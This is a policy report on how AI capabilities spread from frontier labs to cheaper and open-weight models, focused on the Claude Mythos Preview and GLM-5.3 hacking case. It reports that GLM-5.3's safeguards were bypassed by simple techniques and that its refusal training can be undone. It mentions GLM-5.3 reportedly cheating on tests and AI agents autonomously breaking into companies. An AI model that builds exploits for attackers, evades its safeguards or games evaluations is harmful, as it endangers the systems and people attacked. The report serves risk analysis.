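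Suppose training becomes ten times as efficient. A model that used to cost $100 million now costs $10 million, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $1 billion, which they call the performance effect.

Efficiency improvements reduce the cost of creating a given capability and also let a fixed budget buy a more capable model, so large investors tend to find a dangerous capability first and others reach it later. Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to create at today's efficiency, and that efficiency improves sixfold a year. A large investor spends $100 million on each training run, a smaller company $1 million and a hobbyist $1,000. The large investor gets the capability after 1.3 years, the company after 3.9 and the hobbyist after 7.7. By then, the large investor's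 $100 million buys a model that would cost $100 trillion today.

The delay between two actors matching the same earlier model is ln(r)/ln(g) years, where r is the ratio of the larger budget to the smaller and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If one budget is 100 times the other, the delay is 2.6 years when efficiency improves sixfold a year and 6.6 years when it doubles.

This version assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone learns of new algorithms at once. But leaders' budgets have grown much faster than everyone else's. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Bigger budgets let the leaders reach a capability sooner, but they don't help others reach it sooner. Secrecy also slows the others down. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost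 none of this for GPT-4.

Developing some dangerous capabilities may not require a large investor. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people design biological weapons.

### What the head start offers defenders

An adaptation buffer is the time defenders have to prepare before a frontier capability becomes widely available. Pilz and colleagues argue that defenders can use the leaders' models during this time, because those models remain more capable than the ones that have just become cheap. For example, a leading model could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even on a task where better models no longer help, a large investor can run far more copies than a small attacker.

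How much this helps depends on the attacker and the task. The performance gap is widest against individuals, while an authoritarian state could train models much closer to the frontier. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

Defenders may also need legal permission and money. A program that repairs computer networks on its own needs access to them, and protecting people from AI-written manipulation may mean monitoring their private messages. Companies may not build such tools unless governments pay for them.

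Pilz and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't estimate how long the buffer lasts or how much defenders achieve during it. A better model lowers the hazard only if somebody uses it in time. If a leading model finds a flaw two years before attackers can, but a hospital never installs the fix, the hospital is no safer.

### How fast the price falls

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability because most tests are too hard for old models or too easy for new ones. They then assumed that capability equals k × ln(F) + b, where F is the number of training operations, k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms.

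The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

This estimate is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, a figure that Ho and colleagues distrust and can't explain. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. An estimate from 2024 was about threefold, and cheaper chips add a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

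The table shows what it would cost to match a $100 million training run in later years if only the algorithms improved.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $33 million | $3.7 million | $410,000 |
| Sixfold | $17 million | $460,000 | $13,000 |
| Twentyfold | $5 million | $12,500 | $31 |

With cheaper chips as well, the sixfold case falls to about $210,000 after three years and $3,500 after five.

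Nobody will match a five-year-old frontier model for $31, and $13,000 is doubtful too. Actual prices fell more slowly in the cases Pilz and colleagues cite. Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. The ImageNet price fell about 3.8-fold a year. Both rates include the gains from cheaper chips.

The calculation also overstates what a newcomer could do. It covers only the final training run, but a newcomer would also have to pay for staff, data and failed attempts. Large training runs are hard to engineer and need skilled researchers. The sixfold rate comes from leading models, whose developers keep many of their methods secret. A newcomer would have to rediscover those methods or do without them.

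Frontier models need less compute than many outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

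*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Forum user Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more.

Even so, 10^26 operations are far beyond a small group's means. At 10^17 operations per dollar, a price based on 2021 hardware, they would cost $1 billion. If the number of operations per dollar has grown 1.3-fold a year since then, the cost would be about $270 million.

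### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones, but didn't have enough data to test this. If the savings are larger in large runs, the sixfold rate will be too high for small actors. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

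Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this pattern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, which together gave less than a tenfold gain. From other papers, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested gave less than another tenfold, so the total at small scale was below a hundredfold.

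In experiments across a range of small sizes, the advantage of transformers, the design behind today's language models, over an older design called the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the transformer's advantage was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and the other innovations brought the total gain to about 3,360-fold.

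Over the eleven years, a 3,360-fold gain averages about 2.1-fold a year, while a hundredfold gain averages only 1.5-fold. With cheaper chips included, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget is nearly seven years behind if the yearly gain is 1.5-fold, and a little over two years behind if it is sixfold.

A frontier capability first requires a large run, so its price may fall quickly at first and more slowly later. Suppose researchers make five improvements like the one in Davidson's example, and the savings shrink steadily as runs get smaller. Each improvement would apply to a smaller run than the last, so a run of 10^25 operations would become about 255 times cheaper, compared with 1,024 times if every improvement kept its fourfold saving. The price would fall most slowly as it approached what an individual can pay.

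Some measured progress may also come from growing budgets. If developers train the same kind of transformer with more compute every year, its advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year without any new inventions. People with fixed budgets don't benefit from that growth.

The evidence for scale-dependence has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, so their estimate for 2023 budgets is a very long extrapolation. Their study covers innovations only up to 2023 and includes no experiments on training data, which matters a great deal.

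Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with public datasets and training methods from different years between 2019 and 2025. In training runs of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A sixfold gain every year would total nearly 47,000-fold over the same period.

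Patel and Han's result is probably the better guide to what a newcomer can do, since anyone can use the same data and methods. But they used fairly easy tests and studied only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their result is weak evidence about the later stages, which have produced much of the recent progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly favored large scales, but suggests this may be because developers were expanding their compute and wanted algorithms that used it well. If so, few people have looked for improvements that work at small scales, and researchers with small budgets may still find some.

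The same paper describes an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms don't increase capability for an actor who can't afford more compute. Only cheaper chips would help, and with compute per dollar growing 1.3-fold a year, it would take almost 18 years to make up a hundredfold difference in budgets.

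### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models with small training budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. They compare developers by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In their formula, loss is 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is compute adjusted for better algorithms. More compute lowers the loss, but never below 1.7.

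One model compares a leading AI developer, whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from better algorithms (2.8-fold a year) and cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year). The leader pulls ahead at first, but later has little left to gain. With these inputs, the gap between them is widest after about 3.3 years and has halved by about the ninth year. With an older formula for loss, the gap is widest after about ten years.

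Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which rules can target a few organizations and those organizations can develop safety procedures. A small group can also accumulate power during this period.

Their data on actual models support only part of the argument. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) have come much closer to the best models at any price. But when they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. This suggests that people with small budgets are catching up in the models they can run, but it is unclear whether they are catching up in the models they can train.

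How much extra computing power helps also depends on the task. A smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the fastest supercomputer has no advantage for that purpose, although it would still beat the phone. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the performance gap always closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a success rate. On a measure without a limit, and under some conditions on how it grows, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which hardly anything does.

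Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose a leader has 90 times as much compute as a small developer, and a project consists of 100 steps, all of which must succeed. If the small developer's model fails on 2% of steps and the leader's on 1%, the small developer completes the project 13% of the time and the leader 37%. If both error rates then fall tenfold, to 0.2% and 0.1%, the success rates rise to 82% and 90%. The gap on this project has shrunk by more than half, but the leader can still complete a project about twice as long with the same chance of success.

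Some dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, resemble the fixed project. Once a cheap model can do that reliably, a better model doesn't make it less dangerous. Other capabilities, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit or the speed at which a model exploits new flaws, have no obvious limit. In those cases, actors with larger budgets keep an advantage, which helps defenders if they have the larger budgets.

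Scale-dependent progress is consistent with the meek-models argument. Fogelson and colleagues show that it has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending, so it delays convergence without preventing it. Secret algorithms also delay convergence, but small developers still catch up on a fixed task if shared progress continues. These long-run results would hold even if catching up took several decades. The length of the delay matters for the hazard floor, since a delay of twenty years gives defenders ten times as long to prepare as a delay of two.

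Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies to newer training methods. An AI model that learns by trial and error, or from text it generated itself, isn't only imitating a fixed body of human writing, so it may not run into the same diminishing returns.

### The price of running a model

Someone who already has a model only has to pay to run it. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across six tests and several levels of performance, the yearly drop ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest drops were the most recent, so they may not last.

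Other measures give lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems but only 3.2-fold on another. It also notes that much of the progress on advanced tests required more expensive models. The cost of matching last year's best model therefore falls even when this year's best model is more expensive to use.

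*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.1 years among the cheapest models (about a 1.9-fold fall per year) and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones (about 1.6-fold). These declines are much slower than those Epoch AI reports, presumably because the models in each price range also keep improving.

Prices can also fall without any technical progress. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* shows that prices fell significantly less for open-license models than for models overall, and suggests that cheap open models may have pushed other companies to charge less. Smaller profit margins lower what customers pay, but not the computing power needed to run a downloaded model at home.

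Reductions in the cost of running models still help small actors more than reductions in the cost of training them. In the meek-models calculation, someone who can run a model ten times larger benefits from about a hundred times as much training compute, because developers train larger models on more data. The benefit ends when the user can afford to run the largest model available.

### Ways around the training bill

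People who can't afford to train a capable model can download one, copy a stronger model's outputs, steal its weights or buy access from a reseller. All four can bring a capability to small actors sooner than the access effect would.

**Downloading weights** is the simplest route, because one developer pays for the training and everyone else pays only to run the model. How far users lag behind the leader therefore depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish weights, not on their own. With yearly gains of sixfold from algorithms and 1.3-fold from chips, a developer with about an eighth of the leader's budget would be one year behind. The best open models' actual lag in February 2026 was shorter. A hobbyist training a model with $1,000 would be much further behind, but can download the developer's model on the day of its release.

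Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student learns from worked answers, so it has less to discover from ordinary text or by trial and error. In an invented example, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $10,000, while the teacher might have cost $100 million to train. Training the student would cost extra. Distillation can also pass on some of the benefits of a secret training method without revealing the method.

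Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the data behind the sixfold estimate because a student model's capability may depend heavily on compute that isn't counted in its own training. The estimate may therefore understate how quickly the cost of catching up falls for a newcomer who can distill an existing model, though it overstates this for one who has to start from nothing. Gundlach and colleagues' meek-models paper treats distillation as a way to transfer much of a large model's performance to a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Neither paper measures how much of a teacher model's most dangerous abilities a student would learn.

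Distillation has several limits. The teacher must already exist, so distillation can help the student's developer catch up sooner but not reach new capabilities first. The student has to be large and capable enough to learn from the teacher's answers, and it may learn little about subjects they don't cover. If the teacher refuses dangerous requests, its answers won't contain the most dangerous knowledge. A developer that sells access to the teacher can also watch for customers collecting answers in bulk and close those customers' accounts, although bulk collection is harder to notice when it is spread across many small accounts. None of these protections applies if the teacher's weights are public.

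Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may try to steal a leading model's weights. A successful thief gets the frontier model immediately, without having to train it, and the developer can't monitor how it is used. If the thief keeps the weights private, only one more actor gains the model's capabilities. If the thief publishes the weights, the result is the same as an open release, except that the developer never had a chance to test what the model could do without its safeguards.

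**Resold access.** A reseller opens accounts with a developer and lets other people use them. The customers may be people the developer would have refused, and they get the newest model without delay. But they never hold the weights, and the developer's safeguards still apply. The developer can also close the accounts or withdraw the model, so resale by itself doesn't create a hazard that outlasts the developer's control.

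## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: how long a restricted capability stayed restricted

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market because it was so good at hacking. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came close to it on some tests. This episode allows a direct estimate of the diffusion lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in an open-weight model.

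### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. It withheld the model from commercial release and offered it for defensive use through a program called Project Glasswing, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner doesn't want, such as run an attacker's commands. According to the same paper, Anthropic expected many other models to gain this ability eventually, so it tried to create an adaptation buffer, a period in which trusted defenders would have the ability first. Project Glasswing participants used this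 period to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the model rivaled Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an agent and cost about half as much to run. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was less favorable and rated the model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

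Part of CAISI's evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score counts how many of 16 abilities the exploit demonstrates, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview scored 57%, Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. In early July, then, no open-weight model was close to Mythos Preview at this task.

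That changed with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. The weights therefore became public around August 28.

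GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that all of the improvement came from further training by trial and error and in synthetic environments. Z.ai raised the model's ExploitBench score from about 21% to more than 50% in ten weeks without paying for another large pretraining run. Estimates of diffusion based on the cost of pretraining would miss such a gain. Since GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another developer with enough computing power could have tried the same thing.

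In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it around four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In tests Anthropic published on September 29, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but could also benefit defenders.

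Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, which gives its model weights away. It therefore has a commercial interest in finding that Z.ai's model is dangerous and its own are well protected. The comparison with Claude's safeguards comes from Anthropic's own tests, so it deserves some caution.

Evidence of GLM-5.3's capability also comes from outside Anthropic. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench itself, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 52%, against 33% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. It reached the test's highest level, in which an exploit takes control of what the program does next, on eight of the 41 tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2.

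*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios given to it by the security company Irregular. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview. It scored 52% in the Japanese institute's test, 54% in Z.ai's and 61% in CAISI's, while Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three tries at each task and kept the best, while the Japanese institute allowed one. From April 7 to August 28 is 143 days, a little under five months. The frontier had advanced by then, with the leading US models averaging 76% on the same test in the summer.

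### What Z.ai could no longer take back

Anthropic could still admit more users to Mythos Preview, close an account, improve a filter that let something through, or withdraw the model. Z.ai had the same options during its two-week delay but lost them when it published the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

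Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 included systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and users can undo it. The other two are separate systems that anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model.

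*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. A temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if the partners find and fix serious flaws while it lasts. But two weeks is short, because maintainers have to write each fix and users then have to install it.

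A permanent decision also has to rest on what people know when they make it, and the outside assessments of GLM-5.3 came later. CAISI's came nearly three weeks after the weights were released, and Anthropic's came after a month. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 2 that advanced exploit-building had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, but it had tested GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 had already been public for five weeks.

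In the Japanese institute's first test, GLM-5.3 scored a misleadingly low 4%, well below its predecessor. According to the logs, it never called the tool that grades exploits on 32 of the 41 tasks, so no exploit it built for those tasks could count. The testers changed three settings that control how the model receives its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 52%. They couldn't tell how much each change had contributed.

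Attackers can make the same kind of adjustments, with no time limit. The Japanese institute warns that users of open-weight models can freely change the tools, information and methods they try, so failing to find an ability in one test doesn't show that the model lacks it. A score on the day of release is closer to a minimum, because people may get more out of the same weights a year later, when nobody can recall them.

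The benefits of a release are permanent too. AISI points out that users can run open-weight models privately, adapt them, and rely on them without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw them. Z.ai argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should not have to depend on a few closed companies for advanced defensive tools. The experience of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supports this argument. It used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on leading US models had hindered its work.

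Z.ai's argument is strongest for defenders whom closed developers turn away or never admit. Defenders outside Project Glasswing did not get Mythos Preview's help during the 143 days, so the restriction gave them little or no buffer of their own. They could benefit only by installing fixes for flaws that participants had found.

### AISI's measurement of the lag

AISI published its study in July, before GLM-5.3 existed. The study compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The lag is the time between the releases of an open model and the closed model it performs most like.

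The larger part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

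The other part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. AISI used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attempted the attack ten times. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier of hacking even at release.

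Together, these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 gave a lag of 6 to 10 months, so it seems to have shortened.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Somebody with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with either Opus model, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. The extra runs help a lot if the model occasionally gets past a difficult step, but not if it never can. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other providers' machines, so actual costs may differ.

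Building an exploit with GLM-5.3 is cheap too. The Japanese institute estimated that all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679 to run, or about $85 for each of the eight that reached the highest level.

AISI says its study probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer networks. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

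The most important limit of the 4-to-7-month lag is that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from February and earlier. In April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The lag did not show that open models would repeat those jumps as quickly, and GLM-5.3 was the first real test of whether they would.

### Why the measurements disagree

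Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, compared with CAISI's estimate of four months for the same model. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate, so by that measure open models had not been catching up.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) also measured general ability. For each open model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of AI progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

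| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, several tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, reported by AsiaOne | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, several tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
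| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking. Much of this difference comes from the choice of tasks. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at building exploits. The ranking of closed models also varies by test. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and slightly behind it on a set of hacking puzzles.

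Open models have been weakest at complete exploits and long attacks. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind in general ability by Raschka's measure. But when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it in the summer, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 76% for the leading US models (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). It never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code, while the US models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks.

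On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of its ten runs. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six out of ten in May. A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker, because ten independent tries would give a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed try may alert the defenders.

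The Decoder suggests that distillation explains Kimi K3's uneven results. A US official had accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about building exploits. If this is right, filters on a closed model can lengthen the lag for a particular dangerous ability. They didn't lengthen it by much here, because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking directly and released it about a month after Kimi K3. On seven of the 41 tasks in the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 built exploits that could run any code.

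GLM-5.3 still looks further behind on long attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different test. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is at the start of the same progression, its lag on long attacks is about eight months, roughly twice CAISI's overall figure.

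Models' memory of code from training distorts some of these tests. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also drew on remembered code, so the effect on the lag is unclear. The Japanese institute has a similar worry about ExploitBench. The flaws it uses and their fixes have been public for some time, so a model that does well on them may do worse on new flaws.

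Estimates of the lag also differ in when they start counting. Raschka counts from the first closed model that the public could use, and points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Ergo's 175 days start on June 9, when Fable 5 was released. If Mythos Preview would have reached the same score when it was announced on April 7, counting from that date would add 63 days, making the lag nearly eight months. Counting from when Anthropic first had the model working would add more, but only Anthropic knows how much.

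The right start date depends on the question. To measure a developer's lead, one would start with its private models. The adaptation buffer begins later, because defenders first need access to the model. For participants in Project Glasswing, it began on or soon after April 7.

The lag also depends on the end date used to measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days between November 4 and December 3 because 29 days had passed, not because the model got worse. If another open model overtakes it after three months, the lag of the best open model will have risen from 64 days to about 155 before dropping again, and the average over that period would be about 110 days. Likewise, Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 would point to January or February if counted back from the release of the weights, and to March or April if counted back from the figure's publication in mid-October. Only the later range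 includes Mythos Preview.

The useful figure for a hazard floor is the time a given capability took to reach open models, which doesn't change after the release. The lag at release measures that time only for the model's newest capability. A new open model also brings lesser abilities that earlier open models lacked, and frontier models have had some of those for much longer. The 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore the shortest for any capability that was new in that release, and the average was longer.

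None of these measures shows what an attacker can do if the closed developers refuse to serve them. CAISI tested the closed US models with some of their safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. For an attacker who can't get past them, the best hacking model available may already be an open one, even if it is months behind what Anthropic or OpenAI can do in a laboratory.

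### What the lag decides

The diffusion lag determines when a capability joins the hazard floor. Even if Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for years, the ability to build exploits would still have become public around August 28, because Z.ai developed it independently. On ExploitBench, the lag was a little under five months.

A lag this long barely changes the long-run floor by itself. In the earlier model of fading risks, where defense halves each capability's effect every five years, the floor still averages 0.18% a year if every capability arrives five months later. Over a century, the delay removes about five months of that hazard, or 0.075 percentage points out of roughly 18.

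The lag can lower the floor only if defenders use it. If they start work when a capability appears at the frontier and keep their previous pace, a five-month lag lets them remove about 6% of each capability's effect before the capability becomes public. That lowers the average floor from 0.18% to 0.17%. A two-year lag would let them remove 24%. But if defenders with early access worked twelve times as fast, they would halve each capability's effect in five months, so even the short lag would halve the floor. The figures and the model behind them are invented, but they suggest that a program such as Project Glasswing should be judged by how much its participants fix while they have the lead.

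While the lag shrinks, open models gain capabilities faster than the frontier does. If the lag fell from eight months to five and a half (the midpoints of AISI's two ranges) over a year, twelve months of frontier progress would reach open models in nine and a half months. This speed-up is temporary, because the lag can't fall below zero. Once the lag stops shrinking, open models would gain capabilities at the same rate as the frontier.

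The lag also doesn't show how much harm will follow. Benchmark scores don't reliably predict how many people will attempt something catastrophic or how often they will succeed. ExploitBench runs V8 without the browser's surrounding protections, so an exploit that works there may do no harm to a real user. Such protections are not always enough, and Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for Firefox. But even a successful break-in is usually far from catastrophic.

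Five months may not be typical of dangerous capabilities in general. AISI says that its results apply only to hacking. Z.ai could train GLM-5.3 quickly in part because a computer can check within moments whether an exploit works. Open models might take longer to catch up in fields where checking a result requires a slow laboratory experiment.

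## The cyberattacks of autumn 2026: what wider access did to actual harm

GLM-5.3's weights have been public since around August 28, 2026, which gave attackers more than three months to use them by early December. Cyberattacks increased that autumn, in some places very steeply. Showing that open weights caused the increase is much harder, and estimating the chance of a catastrophe from the number of attacks is harder still.

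### From September to late November

On September 25 a hacker set AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites. Over the next few weeks, with no further action from the hacker, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) puts the AI bill at about $5,000, or roughly $4 per target and $50 per break-in. The hacker used both DeepSeek, whose weights are public, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which is closed. In mid-October another agent attacked the coding platform OpenCode nonstop for two days. The attackers got into some users' accounts and spent their money, in a few cases as much as $1,700.

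A rush of announcements of serious software flaws followed later in October, and people began calling it "Black October". The newsletter writer Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gives two examples: flaws in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code, and PHP2Shell, which affected PHP, a programming language many websites run on.

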